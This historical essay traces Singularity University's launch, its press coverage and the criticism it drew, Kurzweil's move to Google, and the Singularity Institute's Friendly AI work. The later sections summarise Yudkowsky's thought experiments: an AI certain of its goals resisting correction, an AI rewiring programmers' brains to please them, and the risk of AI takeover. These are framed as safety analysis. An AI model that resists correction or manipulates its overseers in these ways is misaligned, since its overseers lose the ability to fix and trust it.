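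By the end of 2012, the older meaning of "singularity" had become less common, even among the people who cared most about it. That December, the Singularity Institute, a research group founded in 2000 to study self-improving AI, sold its name and annual conference to Singularity University. In the university's press release (Singularity University, 2012), the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, said the word's meaning had "broadened" and that the institute would change its name so that nobody would confuse the two organisations.

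### Coverage from the launch to 2012

Much of the launch coverage followed the school's description of itself. Pae's *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems*, in the Los Angeles Times, described a summer programme that would help very clever students keep up with technology and then address poverty, hunger and pandemics. Pae credited the idea to Kurzweil's book but did not explain what the singularity was.

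The Financial Times was more guarded. Its reporter David Gelles described a school for futurists and, according to MediaPost's *Google, NASA Launch Singularity University* (2009), noted that Kurzweil's predictions had made him "a controversial figure in technology circles". Strickland (2009) was more skeptical still in her post for Discover, *At the New Singularity University, Ray Kurzweil Will Train Young Futurists*. She explained the forecast, pointed out that the school was not accredited, and ended with Douglas Hofstadter's comparison of Kurzweil's ideas to good food mixed with dog excrement. Strickland drew mostly on other outlets' reports, so her post is a better guide to the range of opinion than to the school.

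Some foreign headlines emphasized intelligent machines. The Italian broadcaster RaiNews24 announced that machines more intelligent than us would save us. Cowing's *Singularity University* (2009) collected such headlines for NASA Watch, an independent website, mainly to complain that NASA's own site still had nothing about the school while the rest of the world was reading about it. Readers on the technology forum Slashdot objected to the price. In the discussion under *NASA and Google To Back New "Singularity University"* (2009), one called the school "a black hole to pour money into". Another asked where graduate students were supposed to find $25,000, and why Google had not endowed places for those who could not pay. The question was fair, since the school meant to gather the world's best students.

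In June 2010 the New York Times gave the subject two full pages of its business section, under the headline "Merely Human? That's So Yesterday". Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream* called the article "fairly respectful" and took its publication as a sign that the idea had become mainstream. The launch reports had described a plan, but the Times was able to describe classes. Diamandis told participants he aimed to live for 700 years and, when they chuckled, insisted he was serious. Jason Bobe of the Personal Genome Project cited forecasts that a million people would have had their genomes decoded by 2014, and said the decoding machines would sit in the kitchen next to the toaster. Andrew Hessel, formerly of the biotechnology company Amgen, said building a bacterium would be a school project within ten years.

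Ten years later, it was still work for specialist laboratories. The quotations also show that the school still held Kurzweil's larger hopes. It advertised solutions to poverty and disease, while its lecturers talked to paying guests about extreme longevity. In an angry reply to the Times in Scientific American, John Horgan wondered whether Kurzweil still believed in the singularity or was promoting it to sell books, lectures, food supplements and "university courses". Horgan had no evidence that Kurzweil was insincere, and Kurzweil's bets and published dates count against the charge.

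By July 2012 Wired had reported that Singularity University's leaders were planning to turn the charity into a business, perhaps by the end of the year. Higher Ed Dive (2012) summarised the story and quoted its remark that the mission had once seemed charitable, "but today university overseers see room to make money too". According to state records, a corporation called Singularity Education Group already existed. A spokesman told Wired that the school had made no final decision and was considering becoming a benefit corporation, a Californian legal form for companies that pursue a social purpose as well as profit.

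Wired followed this on 22 August with an article by Ryan Tate, "Robot Professors Come With Singularity University's Massive Upgrade", which also covered the conversion. In May 2013 the magazine's British edition ran a feature, "On the exponential curve: Inside Singularity University". Both headlines sound enthusiastic, but headlines are poor evidence of an article's content. The July story, at least, was ordinary sceptical business reporting about a school whose founding meeting Wired's editor had attended.

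### Criticism and later history

The school completed the change in 2013 and kept "Singularity University" as a brand name. It had never claimed to award degrees, and said it meant to supplement traditional universities rather than replace them. This only partly answers the complaint about accreditation. In his Sorbonne master's thesis, *La Singularity University*, Boët (2019) noted that the statement about degrees appeared in small letters at the bottom of the school's home page. He argued that the word "university" implies neutral knowledge, and that a business funded by technology companies was using the word to teach those companies' outlook.

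Boët also counted Wired among the school's forerunners, along with the WELL (an early online community) and Global Business Network (a consultancy close to the technology industry). He saw all three as networks that served technological optimism. Fred Turner had already traced the magazine to the same Californian circle, so the connection is plausible. But it concerns the Wired of the 1990s and does not show that the magazine promoted the school.

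Socrates, a blogger within the movement who had attended the school, made a different complaint in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*. He accepted the school's aim of educating and inspiring people but doubted that it did this well. He wrote that Wikipedia and the free teaching site Khan Academy did more per dollar with much less hype. He thought the school had succeeded mainly at expanding itself, and that each additional dollar was achieving less, the opposite of the accelerating returns taught in its lectures. The comparison is a little unfair, because the school also sold introductions to investors and other founders, which neither site provides. It is still a good test for an organisation that promised to affect the world on a large scale.

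The most serious accusations came in February 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation titled "Silicon Valley's Singularity University Has Some Serious Reality Problems". It reported that Google had ended a grant of $1.5 million a year, and it described earlier allegations against people connected with the school. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* later listed those allegations as sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination.

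The chief executive, Rob Nail, replied two days after the article appeared, in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018). He wrote that many of the accusations concerned a "predecessor organization" and people who had since left, and that outside audits had repeatedly found the school's employment practices to be in order. He said that the school had decided to suspend and redesign its summer course months before Google reduced its support, and that 14 employees had lost their jobs because of the redesign. He added that Google was still paying for another of the school's projects.

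Nail's reply confirmed the reduced funding and the job losses, and mainly disputed the order of events. His distinction between the old organisation and the new one is weak, because he was already chief executive in December 2012, before the charity became a company, and the name and the founders stayed the same. He left in November 2019, when the organisation announced further staff cuts.

That year the organisation also moved its headquarters from the NASA site to Santa Clara. Singularity University is now a for-profit company that sells executive programmes, digital memberships and events, and takes contributions from individuals, investors and companies. It bought two science and technology news websites, Singularity Hub in 2012 and Futurism in 2019, and sold Futurism two years later.

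### Kurzweil at Google

Kurzweil joined Google on 17 December 2012 as director of engineering. He said in a statement that appeared in 9to5Google's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google* (2012) that he would work on machine learning and language processing. He had not been looking for a job. That July he had met Page, who had read a draft of his next book, *How to Create a Mind*. Kurzweil told Page that he wanted to start a company to build a computer that could understand language, draw inferences and make decisions. According to Press and Appearances' *Deep learning* (2013), it quickly became clear that the project would need data and computing power on Google's scale.

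Kurzweil described his work at Google most fully to Las Vegas Weekly in January 2013. In the interview, excerpted in Press and Appearances' *Q&A* (2013), he said that search engines treated an article as a "bag of words", although its author had written it to convey a meaning. He wanted computers to read billions of web pages and books, understand them at least on some level, and learn what each user cared about. In April, according to Press and Appearances' *How Ray Kurzweil plans to revolutionize search at Google* (2013), he told Forbes that he had joined Google after founding his own companies because only Google had the computing and engineering resources he needed. Wired interviewed him the same month.

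This was a sensible goal, and the language models of the 2020s have largely met it. It was also much narrower than the singularity, but reporters soon conflated the two. Search Engine Land's *Ray Kurzweil's Job At Google* began with his forecast that computers would be smarter than people in 15 years and described making that happen as "a big part of his job". It also reported that, by his own account, his only task was to improve how well Google's computers understood language. Benton Institute's *Meet Google's futurist-in-chief* described him first as "heading Google's artificial intelligence efforts", then as the leader of a team.

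Kurzweil's job at Google changed the coverage because it gave reporters a new reason to take his forecasts seriously. In 2009 the Financial Times introduced him as a controversial futurist whom Google was supporting. After 2012 he was a senior engineer at one of the few companies that might be able to build what he predicted, and readers could mistake a date from his books for a company plan. His evidence for 2029 had not changed. The appointment was not an independent endorsement either, since Page had spoken at the founding of Kurzweil's school and Google had helped fund the school from the start.

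## The Singularity Institute before the risk debate of 2014

The Singularity Institute sold its name and conference to Kurzweil's school in 2012. It had spent the previous 12 years working on how to make sure that a machine much smarter than people has goals that are good for them, a problem that the school's courses barely touched. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky, a young researcher who had attended neither high school nor college, was its only full-time worker in the spring of 2001.

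On 19 April 2001 Wired News, a website owned separately from the magazine, published "Making HAL Your Pal", Declan McCullagh's report on Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI", a nearly book-length document he was circulating in draft. The headline alluded to the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The first full version of the document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), came out on 15 June.

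### The design for a Friendly AI

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people without harming them, even after it has improved itself far beyond the human level. He thought this improvement might take only weeks or hours. He also considered this the safe assumption for a designer, just as the engineer of a toll bridge should plan for ten times the expected traffic. An AI that stayed friendly with almost unlimited power could surely run a city's traffic lights safely, but the reverse might not be true.

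Yudkowsky spent much of the document criticizing the tendency to ascribe human motives to machines. A person punched in the nose wants to punch back because evolution gave people that instinct. A newly built AI might notice only that a fist had hit its nose, and decide to stand somewhere else next time. It could work out that hitting back deters attackers, but it would then hit back only when this served its other goals. Yudkowsky argued that selfishness, resentment and the urge to rebel also depend on complicated mental machinery that natural selection built over millions of years, and that they would not appear in a computer program by accident.

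An AI without spite could still be deadly. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic controller whose programmers had told it only that congestion is bad. It might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, because nothing in its goals counted against this.

The argument about human motives applies best to an AI that programmers write from scratch, which is what Yudkowsky expected. The language models of the 2020s learned from human writing instead, so they picked up human habits that nobody programmed.

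Yudkowsky's design began with the AI's goal system, the part of a mind that compares possible futures and chooses actions that lead to the preferred one. This system contains supergoals, which the mind values for their own sake, and subgoals, which it values only as means. Opening a car door is a subgoal of driving to work, which is a subgoal of earning money. A subgoal's value depends on the AI's prediction that it will lead to a desired outcome. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an outcome has a value of 14.81 and an event has an 83 per cent chance of causing it, so the event has a value of 12.29. If the AI learns that the event does not lead to the outcome, the event loses that value.

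Yudkowsky proposed to make friendliness the AI's only supergoal, so that it would pursue everything else, including its own improvement, only as a means of being friendly. He preferred this to rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which restrain a machine that might otherwise do harm. An AI able to rewrite its own program could remove a restraint, so its builders would already have failed if it stopped pursuing friendliness.

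The hardest part of the design was handling mistakes, since the programmers were almost certain to describe friendliness wrongly at first. An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist correction. If it has three goals and the programmers try to delete one, it will stop them, because it predicts that it would otherwise pursue only two. Yudkowsky's solution was for the AI to treat its supergoals as uncertain guesses about what friendliness is, and the programmers' statements as evidence. A correction would then help the AI towards its goal. In his example, a programmer tells an AI to love its parents, and it concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The improved version asks first, because a ten-second delay does much less harm than destroying the American Midwest by mistake.

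Yudkowsky recognised that uncertainty alone would not make an AI safe. An AI that learned from its programmers' reactions might come to value the reactions themselves, and rewire the programmers' brains to keep them satisfied. To prevent this, he wanted the AI to consider why the programmers had said something, and to follow what they would want if they were sane and better informed. The aim was sensible, but it had yet to be turned into a program. Yudkowsky predicted that friendliness would take at most a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI, but offered little evidence for this estimate.

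### The demand for running code

Yudkowsky wrote to McCullagh on the day the story appeared, and McCullagh sent extracts to his own mailing list. In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky (2001) praised the headline and the summary but thought there was too much about himself. By his account, the story covered his life, the institute's aims and other people's opinions, but did not explain what the singularity was or describe any feature of the design. He would have liked a mention of uncertain supergoals, or just the remark that "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do". His complaint was specific and easy to believe, since a self-taught young man made a better news story than a plan for a machine that did not exist.

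Some transhumanists on the Extropians mailing list were also unimpressed. Eugene Leitl wrote that Yudkowsky was real but his project was not, and endorsed an anonymous verdict: "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." In *Making HAL Your Pal*, Adrian Tymes (2001) agreed. He had offered months earlier to help build Flare, software in which the AI could operate. Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for some notes, and he was still waiting. Tymes argued that anyone who builds a complex system should publish even incomplete notes, so that others can see what is missing. He still thought the project had promise. He gave at best a few per cent chance that Yudkowsky's handling of the sudden publicity would decide between a singularity with Friendly AI by 2010 and one with unfriendly AI in 2030 or later.

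Yudkowsky (2001) replied in the same thread that the institute's one full-time worker was too busy with "Friendly AI" to start on Flare. Earlier, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had asked how to make his company's system, Webmind, friendly, and Yudkowsky wrote a paper within about a week. Webmind then collapsed, and Yudkowsky lost his test case.

The critics were right that nobody could judge the design properly without a program to test. But Yudkowsky's argument that a powerful AI with badly chosen goals would be dangerous did not depend on code, and they did not answer it.

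### Yudkowsky, Joy and Kurzweil

Joy feared that people would misuse new technologies or lose control of things that copy themselves, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. Yudkowsky agreed that extinction was possible. He cited the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had listed 11 ways humanity might suddenly end and ranked badly programmed superintelligence as the fourth most likely.

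But Yudkowsky rejected relinquishment, for much the same reason as Virginia Postrel. He wrote that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger. He expected computers to keep improving and make AI easier to build, first for countries that ignored a ban, then for small groups, and eventually for a lone hacker in a basement. He also opposed regulation because he expected Congress to demand unworkable restraints. He wanted careful researchers to build a Friendly AI first, ideally before nanotechnology matured, since such an AI could help people manage other dangers.

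This reasoning is risky because anyone who trusts their own design can use it to justify building a superhuman AI as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky himself thought the first one had to work on the first try. He also admitted that careless projects would overtake careful ones if computing power became abundant enough. He thought humanity might in that case survive ten leading projects, but not a hundred.

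Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, so the superhuman minds of 2045 would be partly human. According to *The Intelligent Universe*, a summer 2010 feature in the magazine *Maisonneuve*, Yudkowsky used to challenge Kurzweil from the audience at conferences by asking whether the singularity would be good or bad and what people could do about it, and Kurzweil had no answer. Kurzweil's 2005 book did discuss protection from unfriendly AI, and he joined the institute as an adviser and later sat on its board. The disagreement still mattered, because merging protects nobody if a separate machine becomes superhuman first. AI has since advanced much faster than brain implants, which makes that outcome look more likely.

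### The Singularity Summits

The institute reached a larger public through the Singularity Summit, an annual two-day conference that it founded with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the talks from every year. At the first Summit, held at Stanford University in 2006, Bostrom spoke on existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival, and Yudkowsky spoke on the "intelligence explosion" that might follow if an AI could repeatedly improve itself. Other speakers included Kurzweil, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and Sebastian Thrun, who worked on self-driving cars. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* would later take the argument about AI to a much wider audience.

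In 2007 Yudkowsky gave a talk on the challenge of Friendly AI, but none of the talk titles listed for 2008 mentions the subject. The 2008 speakers discussed Moore's law, personal genomics and social robots, and Kurzweil debated two of his critics, John Horgan and Glenn Zorpette. Gary Wolf, who had profiled Kurzweil for Wired, spoke in 2009. The 2010 speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, as well as the magician James Randi and an expert on the minds of parrots. Judging by their titles, which are only a rough guide to content, many of these talks had little to do with the institute's central worry.

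Journalists at the 2009 Summit in New York mostly wrote about the other subjects. Myers (2009), in the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence*, reported that more than 800 people attended and that tickets cost $498. Two hedge fund managers had flown in from London because they considered the singularity vital to long-term investment. The crowd especially liked a talk on robotic cars. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, said that people living after the singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are today. Myers did not explain how the institute hoped to prevent this, and concluded that the speakers seemed to have "our best interests at heart". The article's sceptic, a doctoral student at Berkeley who had not attended, said nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity.

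The science journalist Carl Zimmer opened his long report for Playboy (2010) with the philosopher David Chalmers asking whether a person would survive having their mind uploaded into a computer. Zimmer then covered memory drugs, brain implants and Kurzweil's hopes of immortality, and checked the claims with outside scientists. The neuroscientist Olaf Sporns dismissed uploading, but thought research was moving towards machines with mental processes like ours. The danger came up only at the end, when the psychologist Gary Marcus worried that somebody might build a machine able to increase its own intelligence. Neither Myers nor Zimmer mentioned Yudkowsky or Friendly AI, although Yudkowsky had spoken at that Summit about cognitive biases and giant risks.

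The institute shared the blame with the reporters. In "Creating Friendly AI," Yudkowsky had imagined a Friendly AI that would offer everyone the choice of uploading and a six-billionth share of the Solar System. The institute then presented its warning and its hopes on the same stage, where Kurzweil drew the loudest applause.

Maisonneuve explained the worry much better. The article described a superintelligence that exists to make paperclips and might take people apart for their atoms without disliking them. It also described the institute's hope that an AI with good initial values would keep them, just as Gandhi would have refused a pill that turned him into a killer. By the same reasoning, an AI with bad values would keep those too. The magazine objected that giving an AI human values was anthropomorphic, the mistake the institute itself warned against. This was a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky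 had warned people not to assume that human motives would appear by themselves, but designers can still try to put human values in. The magazine had a better point about who would choose the values. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had spoken at the 2007 Summit, told the magazine that "Software is political" and that advanced AI would be political too.

Dale Carrico pressed the political objection much harder. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, a post on his blog, Carrico (2007) called Yudkowsky "an authoritarian High Priest awaiting the arrival of the Robot God". Carrico thought that singularitarians preferred rule by experts to democratic debate, and that they had turned God's traditional attributes into predictions about technology. He considered them marginal but studied them because they expressed in a pure form attitudes he saw throughout the technology industry.

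"Creating Friendly AI" gives some support to the charge of elitism. Yudkowsky trusted the cleverest researchers more than Congress, and thought a single AI would probably end up acting as an operating system for the whole Solar System. But someone who rejects the movement's politics still needs to answer its question about an AI's goals, and Carrico did not answer it.

### The sale of the Summit and the new name

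By the end of 2012 the Summit was well established. In an announcement for a talk at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, the institute claimed about 1,000 attendees and named Wired among the media that had covered the event. But the institute had just sold the conference, and Singularity University planned to rebuild it around its own courses. In the *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that the institute had spent 12 years largely on building a movement and would now put much more of its money into research. Most of the proceeds from the sale would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". The newsletter also repeated the warning that at some point in the next hundred years an advanced AI might displace humanity without malice, simply by using up resources that people need to survive.

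On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that it had chosen a very general name because researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation that sounded narrow or "partisan". A reader of the discussion site LessWrong, commenting on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, welcomed the change because the word "Singularity" had mostly lost its meaning.

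A few weeks before the sale, four people spent a week at the institute's Berkeley office working on the mathematics of Friendly AI. One of them, Paul Christiano, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). That same month, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in the statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026).
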